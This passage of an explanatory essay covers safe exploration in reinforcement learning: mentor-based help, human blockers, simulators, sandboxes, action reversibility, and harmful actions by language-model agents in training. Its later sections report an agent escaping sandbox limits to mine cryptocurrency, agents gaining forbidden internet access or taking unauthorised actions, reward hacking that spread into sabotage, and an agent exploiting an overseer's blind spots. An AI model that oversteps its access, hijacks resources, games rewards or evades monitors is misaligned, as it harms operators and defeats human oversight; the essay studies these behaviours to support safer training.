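Kosoy proved that regret grows at most as the three-quarter power of the agent's planning horizon, and that the number of delegations grows roughly as its fourth root. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent can eventually perform much better than a cautious but mediocre advisor. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the designers must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular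 horizon in advance.

### Small risks over many rounds

Both methods keep a probability for every environment they consider, which is usually too much to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid this by having the agent judge how similar its situation is to earlier ones. They also change what the agent tries to maximise. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

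μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. In ordinary learning theory, an average loss of 0.001 per round would count as close to perfect. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, the agent must survive each one with probability of about 0.99999. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's, and they want it to approach zero as T grows.

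The agent never learns how risky its actions were. It can only ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. To apply the answers elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′, and L is a constant. The formula means that if the mentor took an action in a very similar situation, taking it now is almost as safe as asking again.

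Plaut and colleagues proved that this is not enough by itself. If the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its regret in the worst case approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places all possible situations on a line and divides the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

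The positive result requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting where no mistake is catastrophic. One example is braking whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, as long as the situations the agent meets don't cluster too tightly around that distance. The agent uses a standard algorithm called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor. Before following Hedge's choice, the agent looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action, and it asks the mentor for help if it finds none close enough.

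Because Hedge keeps mistakes rare and the similarity check limits the harm from each one, total regret and the rate of questions both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The 2024 paper dealt only with survival and left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions permanently change the environment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can, under similar assumptions. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let them act separately, and measure regret as the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor's first move leads to "Heaven", where every reward is 1, and the agent's leads to "Hell", where every reward is 0, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, whereas under the forgiving standard it would be zero.

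The proof builds on the survival result. If the agent's actions change the environment in nearly the same way as the mentor's would have, the agent ends up in similar states and collects similar rewards. The theorem covers infinitely many states and does not require resets, which matters because real agents rarely face exactly the same situation twice. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, it guarantees only that the agent's performance will approach the mentor's.

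The number of questions the agent must ask is a serious obstacle. It grows with T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ready for practical use and suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could greatly reduce how many questions it asks.

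### People who block dangerous actions

Researchers had tried human help before most of these theorems existed. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and block any action that would cause a catastrophe, substituting a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, on the person's decisions. This network replaced the person for the rest of training, so if the agent forgot about a danger, the network would still block the unsafe action.

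Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder because the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to catch it. The Blocker probably failed there because the corner looked unlike its training data. An agent looking for reward can therefore find situations that its overseer wasn't trained to handle. The researchers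 spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the human watching time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The 166 is the number of observations per attempt at the forbidden action, and it was small because the untrained agent kept attempting it. If the agent had already learned mostly to avoid the action, attempts would have been about 600 times rarer, and collecting 120 of them would have taken 110 days. A Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the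 estimated watching time was at least a year.

They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. With the simulated gas turbine, a last-moment block would come too late, so the overseer would have to understand the machine well enough to foresee the damage. Cohen and colleagues consider blocking better than Mentee's approach when people can recognise danger as it arises, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments people will avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if an agent tried one. A mentor who demonstrates what to do can still keep the agent away from those sequences.

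Robotics researchers have since reduced the labour. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, an earlier system in which an operator corrects the robot, people controlled the arm for 54% of training steps. Lin and colleagues cut this to 0.77% and raised the average success rate from 84% to 90%. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task.

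Most of the help now came from software. One automatic helper steered the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and another followed a program structured around the task. Together, the software and human helpers still controlled the arm for 56% of steps. People took over mainly early in training, when the policy was most likely to enter unsafe states. Automation has therefore relieved people of most routine correction, but someone still has to stand by during this dangerous early period. Lin and colleagues measured success and human effort, but not how often the arm did something unsafe.

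### Asking about things that have not happened

A person who labels only what an agent has done can't warn it about a danger it hasn't met. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes *ReQueST*, a method in which people judge imagined behaviour instead. The system first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations by experts. It then generates imaginary sequences, a person rates each step, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. The agent starts acting only when the person is satisfied with the predictions.

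The system chooses informative examples. Some are cases where its predictions are most uncertain, and others are unlike anything it has generated before. It also chooses behaviour that it predicts will score very highly, which can expose reward hacking before the agent can do it, and behaviour that it predicts will score very badly, which teaches it about unsafe states.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learned from the agent's real behaviour never learned about the trap. With ReQueST, the crash rate fell from about 90% to zero as the number of questions increased. The method also did well in a car-racing game, but simulated users answered all the questions in both tests.

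*Learning human objectives* leaves realistic three-dimensional environments for later work, and *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) addresses them. It reports about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. That amount could approach zero if people can provide the initial recordings without acting unsafely, for example during work they already do. It was still unknown whether the method works on a physical robot.

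ReQueST solves Saunders and colleagues' problem of waiting for rare catastrophes, because it can generate as many imaginary ones as it needs. But its model of the environment has to be accurate about places the agent has never been. At the fork, a model with no information about either path could not accurately predict what lies along them.

### When the help falls short

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, and an agent that matches its mentor's survival record will have accidents as often as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that if no mentor is almost always safe at some task, it may be better not to use AI for it at all. A surgeon who supervises a surgical robot can draw on years of training and other people's experience, but a mentor who has never seen the fork before, and knows nobody who has, is no more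 able than the agent to choose safely. An existing program can also serve as the mentor, much like the safe starting policies that some other methods use, as long as it stays safe in every situation the agent hands over.

The mentor must also answer in time. In the theorems, the environment pauses while the agent asks. People took 0.8 seconds on average to judge one observation in Pong, and the race car that Wendl and colleagues trained would have made 48 decisions in that time. Saunders and colleagues conclude that human blocking can't work for tasks that are inherently fast. Engineers can slow down a computer task, but this may make learning too slow to be useful. Asking works best for actions that the system can hold until someone has checked them, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

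The hardest requirement is for the agent to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' later method assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how far its situation is from earlier ones, which is like having a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that nobody has one. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only the spots' sizes would treat them as alike and not ask for help.

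Recent tests of agents built on language models suggest that they often fail to ask for missing information even when the need is fairly clear. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover each piece by asking the right question. The best model on database tasks solved about 91% of them when given all the information, but fewer than 40% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. On programming tasks, the best result when agents had to ask was only about a tenth solved.

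Models may also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on workplace tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, and its first question came on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

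The delay matters most when an action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either decline the other or ask about it. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before finding that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. How well a model performed tasks was only weakly related to how well it recognized when to stop, so Liu and colleagues do not expect the problem to disappear automatically as models become more capable.

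These tests involve missing or contradictory information more often than physical danger, and the agents were not learning during them, so they are only indirect evidence about exploration. Still, a mentor is of little use to an agent that asks only after the irreversible step. Agents do seem able to learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding missing or contradictory information and asking relevant questions, and the model improved both at asking and at completing tasks. Training on one type of task also helped with the other.

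Agents can learn which unknown things are too dangerous to try by practising where mistakes do no lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents give children this kind of practice by spending years keeping their surroundings nearly ergodic, meaning that almost any mistake can be recovered from. A child might break an arm but not its neck. Engineers can similarly let an agent make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator or an isolated computer system.

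## The view that dangerous trials belong in simulators and sandboxes

Most robots that learn by trial and error make their dangerous mistakes in a simulator. Engineers write a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, train the agent there, and copy only the finished policy onto the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons for doing this. In a simulator, an agent can learn from events that would be catastrophic in reality, and it learns much faster. The researchers ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card. A real robot making 50 decisions a second would need about 46 days without a break to take as many steps.

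If nothing real can break, the agent doesn't need a cost limit, a safe starting region or a mentor while it learns. It can explore at random and crash any number of times. But the finished policy will be safe only if the simulator modeled the dangers accurately, including rare ones. The agent must also be unable to affect anything outside the simulator during training. Once it leaves the simulator, it must stop exploring or explore far more cautiously.

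### A satellite controller trained on the ground

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used this approach for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Their controller points the satellite in a chosen direction by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. Bad commands could spin the satellite fast enough to strain its antennas and weaken its radio link, and nobody can go up to repair it.

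All the learning therefore took place on the ground. The final version trained for a billion steps, on top of an earlier version's training. The controller acts once a second, so a billion steps in orbit would have taken about 32 years. To make the simulated sensors realistic, the team measured the noise of matching hardware in a cooled vacuum chamber. They also varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis. This technique, *domain randomization*, trains the agent on many versions of the simulator so that its policy doesn't depend on the exact numbers in any one.

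In the first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the earlier version brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. In December, the final version made seven turns in a row and took 44 to 96 seconds to settle each time.

The real wheels had faults that the simulator lacked. A wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds after the controller switched it on, and its speed reading sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. Because of these faults, the satellite held its target for 24 to 76 seconds of each two-minute slot in orbit, compared with 82 to 104 seconds in a simulation of the same seven turns. The controller still handled the faults, although its training had not included them.

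A separate program, the *Safety Cage*, switches the controller off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis or breaks certain other limits. The final round of training also penalised turning faster than 10 degrees per second, to keep the policy well clear of the cut-off. Switching off is safe for InnoCube, unlike for a helicopter in mid-air, because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles.

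Stewart, Chapin and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation and used it to steer NASA's free-flying Astrobee robot aboard the International Space Station (*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, 2025).

### A bridge that moved by one square

An early experiment by Leike and colleagues showed how badly a policy can fail when its surroundings change slightly. In their *lava world*, an agent has to use a bridge to get around a lake of lava. As in the island test, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Rainbow and A2C again trained for a million steps, on a single layout. The researchers then moved the bridge up or down by one square.

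Rainbow's average return on the new layouts was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, whereas an agent that reaches the goal promptly finishes well above zero. The two agents sometimes ran straight at the lava, or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which scores −100.

With only one layout to learn from, an agent can do just as well by memorising a route as by looking for the lava. Leike and colleagues left out other layouts because an agent that had trained on many would have found the test familiar. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training in one fixed simulator, but much weaker evidence against simulation in general. Leike and colleagues suggest that a policy could either detect the lava and react to it, or take the route that stays furthest from the lava in training, which leaves room for error.

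Without such a margin, training tends to produce policies that depend on the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulated car can stop in 20 metres and the real one needs 21. The difference is irrelevant for most driving, but an agent rewarded for arriving sooner will learn to brake as late as the simulator allows, perhaps 20.5 metres from a wall, and the real car will hit the wall.

Rare dangers are particularly hard to simulate because engineers check a simulator against recordings of the real machine, and recordings of normal operation contain few accidents. If a fault is missing from the simulator, the agent will never practise dealing with it unless someone thinks of it and adds it by hand.

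### Making safety carry over to real machines

Domain randomization is now the usual way to prepare a policy for differences between simulation and reality, but it doesn't reliably keep the policy within safety limits. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot entirely in simulation. The policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within their cost limits in the simulator but far exceeded them on both real machines.

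Averaging is part of the problem. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 10 in half of the simulated versions and 40 in the other half. Its average cost is 25, so it passes. If the real machine resembles the second half, its cost will be 40. The real machine may also differ from every simulated version. As and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse reality can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average gap

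The gap is the distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. L measures how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average gap of 0.05 could add almost 5 to the cost. The policy's simulated cost would therefore need to be no more than about 20 to guarantee that its real cost stays within a limit of 25.

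Nobody can measure the gap between the simulator and the real machine without data from the machine, so SPiDR estimates it. At each training step, it runs the agent's action through several versions of the simulator, measures how much their predictions differ, and adds a multiple of that difference to the cost. Predictions for the four-legged robot differed most when it was stumbling or flipping over, so the policy learned to avoid situations where the simulator was unreliable.

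SPiDR's policies met the limit on both real machines. On the race car, they also earned more reward than ordinary domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. The four-legged robot completed every trial with SPiDR but fell in about 88% of trials with RAMU, an earlier method designed to handle simulator errors. These results are good evidence that training in simulation can transfer safely, but five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot are too few to reveal much about rare accidents. A policy that fails once in 20 runs has a 60% chance of completing ten trials without a failure.

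Comparing simulators also can't reveal a danger that is missing from all of them. No version of InnoCube's simulator included the wheel delay, so all of them would have predicted a prompt response. SPiDR's guarantee therefore requires a penalty large enough to cover the true gap between simulation and reality, which the designers have to estimate without seeing it. SPiDR did cope with some missing effects in a test that moved a simulated car into a more realistic simulator, where it was the only method compared that stayed within the limit. However, it may make an agent give up behaviour that is safe in reality because the simulators' predictions about it differ.

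### Learning after the simulator

Engineers usually freeze a policy when they move it to a real machine. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that further learning can destabilise the policy and requires trying actions that may be unsafe. But temperature and lighting vary and parts wear out, so even a simulator that was perfect at first would eventually stop matching real conditions.

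Their method first trains the policy in a widely varied simulation with a limit on harm, then continues training on the real system with the limit cut to a tenth, which still permits some harm. It also penalises changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in simulation, so the policy doesn't lose its general skill as it adapts. They applied this to an industrial robot arm reaching for a series of targets. The arm practised for 100 episodes of at most ten seconds per target, or less than 17 minutes for each.

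*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts how much the policy can change. The method freezes all the weights learned in simulation and trains a small correction to each layer. In the simplest version, the correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so for a layer of 256 by 256 weights, the agent can adjust 512 numbers instead of 65,536. A filter also monitors the robot's tilt and, when the robot is about to exceed a safe angle, switches control to a recovery policy that returns it to standing.

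They tested the method by moving policies from one simulator to another and by training a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The starting policy was deliberately fragile. In trotting, retraining the whole network without protection led to an average of 14.25 falls or crashes. Adding the filter and the recovery policy reduced this to 7.5, and restricting the changes as well reduced it to zero. Jumping was harder, with averages of 69, 17.5 and 2 for the same three methods in the paper's table, although its text reports no failures for the last one. Overall, the method cut retraining time by 46.5%.

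So small changes seem to matter about as much as a safety filter. Both help only if the simulator was roughly right, because a small correction can't turn a bad policy into a good one. Daneshmand and colleagues also warn that safety predictors trained in simulation inherit the simulator's errors. This applies to their own recovery policy, which is also trained in simulation. They try to compensate by varying weights, friction and external forces during training.

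### Practice copies for software agents

An agent that operates a web browser can do damage by deleting records, submitting forms or sending messages. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook for people who train language models, Verma (2026) rules out training such an agent on a live system. Verma recommends using an isolated copy of the site, a *mock back end*, which answers requests without carrying them out, or *dry-run mode*, in which the software goes through the steps of an action but changes nothing. Verma warns that an agent exploring with access to a real delete button could press it ten thousand times in a night.

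The handbook sets out a sequence of stages, and only the last one involves real consequences:

| Stage | Where the agent works | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples | Logs | None |
| Learning which of two actions is better | Logs | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Isolated copy or mock back end | None |
| Final testing | Dry-run mode | None |
| Release | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate, with human confirmation for risky actions |

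The order also makes exploration less wild. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the agent can already produce valid commands and has learned from examples which actions to avoid. Verma puts the safety examples before reinforcement learning because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks would otherwise ignore a safety rule to finish a few more. This advice comes from engineering experience, and the handbook doesn't compare accident rates with and without it.

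Software copies also have a reality gap. Verma describes agents that learn to write commands in one format while the live server expects another, so every command fails after training that seemed perfect. That failure does little damage, but training on a mock email server that accepts every message, with no one reading them, can lead to a worse one. Unless the designers penalise careless messages, the agent learns that sending them has no consequences, and after release it will send them to real people. An isolated copy prevents harm during training, but the agent learns to avoid that harm later only if the copy tracks what its actions would have caused in the real system.

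### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Some actions on real systems are easy to undo, so banning all training on those systems may be stricter than necessary. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a way to distinguish these actions from ones that are hard to undo. They designed it for deciding what a working agent may do without permission, but it could also show where exploration is tolerable.

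| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action that makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit approval |

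An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Editing a private file can qualify if the system saves a copy first, but sending an email can't, because someone who has read the message still knows what it said after it is deleted.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. They put 333 in R0, mostly because these tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 went into R4. Their program treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4, which is a sensible default for an agent that may try anything.

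The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The new ratings matched the original labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and were lower in 6. One reviewer working from suggestions can't establish which labels are correct, but the number of higher ratings suggests that the originals may be too lenient. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

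Experiments showed that the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project, can normally undo a saved change. But when the change completed a merge of two versions, the documented undo command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

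Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, and then a person changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both the agent's mistake and the person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the person's work, but when both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

A reversible action can still cause harm. For example, a mistaken payment may come back a week later, after the account holder has missed the rent. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat severity separately from reversibility, and they do not claim that their classes reduce harm in practice.

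Asking a person to approve every action above R1 would be too slow for training. When they replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs, their program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Someone using an assistant might accept that rate, but a training run of 100,000 episodes would need about 157,000 approvals. An agent that has to explore with such actions therefore still needs a copy of the environment to practise in.

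### Where practice copies run out

Realistic simulators and sandboxes are expensive. Verma calls reinforcement learning in a browser the most costly and fragile stage of training, because each policy update needs fresh attempts in a working browser. Reusing recorded attempts is cheaper, but attempts recorded from a different model don't show what happens when this agent follows its own policy. Verma recommends them only as a warm start. For robots, Josifovski and colleagues consider exact simulation often infeasible. Varying the simulator widely is easier, but it tends to produce policies that are robust but inefficient.

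Some dangers depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as a new drug's side effects or how thousands of people will react to a message, so designers can't build them into a simulator. A simulator can still help an agent learn everything else first, as it did for Wendl and colleagues' race car. But the agent has to explore the unknown part in the real world, with the limits, safe regions or human help that the simulator was meant to replace.

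Isolation is also harder to guarantee for software than for robots. A simulated helicopter cannot hit anyone, but a software agent in a sandbox may send the same commands that it would send to a live system, and the only difference may be an address in a configuration file. If the sandbox contains a working password or an open network connection, the agent's trials can have real effects. Language-model agents have already acted on real systems from environments that their developers believed were closed.

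## What harmful actions by language-model agents in training show

A language model becomes an agent when its developers let it run commands, call other programs and read the results. Developers usually train such agents further by reinforcement learning, and during this training, a few agents have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for. People have explained those actions as exploration, as reward hacking, or as signs of a general tendency the agent learned. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the published evidence only partly distinguishes between the explanations.

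### How a language-model agent explores

*Let It Flow* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training cycle with three stages. First, the agent attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. It issues a command, reads the output, and repeats until the episode ends. A scoring program then gives the whole attempt one reward, such as 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Finally, the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle starts again with the updated model.

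The agent explores because it writes its commands partly at random. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. A temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely token, much as in Boltzmann exploration. In many algorithms, the agent attempts each task several times and the training program compares the scores. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes everything the agent did in the passing attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and makes the steps in the failing attempts less likely, because they scored 0.25 below. If all eight fail, there is no difference in scores to learn from.

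These attempts are far more coherent than the random moves of epsilon-greedy exploration. With 1,000 possible commands, an agent choosing at random would produce a particular sequence of five about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A language model trained on thousands of manuals and forum posts might produce it once in a thousand attempts, because each command makes the next one likely. Amodei and colleagues worried in 2016 that coherent exploration could be more dangerous than random moves, a concern that applies more to these agents than to the game-playing agents of the time.

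Language-model agents also practise on real computers. A sandbox for programming tasks usually contains a working operating system, and the agent's commands have real effects on anything they can reach. Training involves so many attempts that even rare actions are likely to occur. Wang and colleagues' system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. With 20,000 attempts in each round, an action the agent takes once in 100,000 attempts would occur about once every five rounds.

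### Why developers want more exploration

Developers often find that their agents explore too little. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) explain that a pretrained model concentrates on a narrow range of likely outputs, so reinforcement learning mostly refines what the model can already do. The starting model solved 69% of their programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts per problem. The best existing training method they tried raised the success rate on a single attempt to 64%, but could not raise it past 69% because the agent never solved the remaining problems and so had no successes to learn from.

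Raising the temperature for every token does not help much, because it mainly varies details, such as exactly where an agent operating a phone taps the same button. Szot and colleagues instead have the agent write a short strategy in words at a high temperature, then choose actions at a lower one. After a failed attempt, the agent sometimes sees its old strategy, with an instruction to criticise it and write one that fixes its flaws. With this method the success rate rose to 73%, so the agent must have learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 2,048 times.

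The method is useful because different strategies lead to different outcomes, but this variety also gives the agent more ways to do harm. The reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, and none of the changes that Szot and colleagues describe checks whether a new strategy is permitted. They trained their agents on benchmark tasks in coding, phone control, tool use and a simulated household. On a less contained system, an agent that failed because it lacked permission might next try to get around the restriction.

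### The ROME case

Wang and colleagues, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, were training an agent called ROME to use software tools for programming and other tasks. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives its size as 30 billion parameters, small compared with leading models. During training, a cloud firewall reported security violations from the training servers. The agent had made unauthorised network connections and used the team's computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency.

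The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times and in several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes. In the logs of those episodes, they saw that the agent had issued the commands responsible. These actions were neither requested in any task nor needed to complete one.

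Wang and colleagues note that their first warning came from the firewall, not from their training curves. The curves were unlikely to reveal the problem because an agent can pass its tests and misuse the servers in the same episode. The researchers had planned for agents that crashed or damaged their own files. They ran each task in a separate sandbox with its own network restrictions and believed this would contain any failure.

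In response, the researchers went through their logs and classified the unsafe behaviour. Some of it was directly harmful, some broke limits that people had set, and some made the agent's conduct hard to check, for example by concealing a side objective. They then collected and generated tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding task in which the agent could change a protected system file as a shortcut. They also produced example solutions that avoided the hazards, for use in later training. Their account of the incident includes no comparison of violation rates before and after this change, so it provides no evidence that the new training worked.

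### Training pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited a July incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

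On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

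Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after three incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI's July incident also happened in evaluations. Developers run these to measure what a model can do, and the model does not learn from its attempts, so the harm is not part of a learning process. Of the incidents described here, only the ROME case and OpenAI's September incident happened during training. The evaluation incidents are still useful evidence of the habits models learned in earlier training.

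### Three explanations

On the *exploration* account, the agent chose an unusual course of action by chance from the many available to it. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* explained the ROME case this way, suggesting that reinforcement learning had encouraged the agent to explore. If this account is right, the action should be rare and show no steady trend. Suppose a quarter of attempts pass, whether or not they include the action. Training then favours the action by 0.75 in a quarter of cases and disfavours it by 0.25 in the rest. These effects cancel out on average, so the action's frequency may drift, but training doesn't consistently increase it.

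*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by finding the answers to a test instead of working them out. If reward hacking explains a harmful action, attempts that include the action should score better than other attempts at the same task, and the action should become more frequent during training. It should also be most common on tasks the agent cannot solve honestly, because cheating gains the most there.

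A *learned disposition* is a general tendency, such as acquiring resources or ignoring restrictions, that affects the agent's behaviour in many tasks, including some where it brings no reward. It should persist after training ends and show up in unrelated tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the ROME case with *convergent instrumental goals*, the idea that a capable agent will tend to seek access and resources whatever its task, because they are useful for almost any goal.

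| Explanation | Frequency during training | Reward for attempts with the action | If sampling is made less random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Low, with no steady trend | Same as other attempts | Becomes much rarer |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Higher than other attempts | Continues where it pays |
| Learned disposition | Depends on how the agent acquired it | May be no higher | Continues, even on unrelated tasks |

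The same action can have more than one explanation. Training can reinforce an action only after the agent has taken it, so reward hacking can't explain the first occurrence in a run unless earlier training rewarded something similar. Once the agent happens to take an action that earns reward, training can make that action common, and a habit of cheating can then spread to other behaviour.

Hubinger (2025) and co-workers at Anthropic and Redwood Research showed that reward hacking can produce a harmful disposition. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about malicious goals and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating,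 the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What the published record can distinguish

Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation for ROME's mining. Mining doesn't help a program pass its tests, and it takes computing capacity away from the training run. The network connections are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues withheld the test files until the agent had finished each task, so an agent trying to cheat would have had a reason to look for the files elsewhere. But the researchers do not report that ROME was looking for them.

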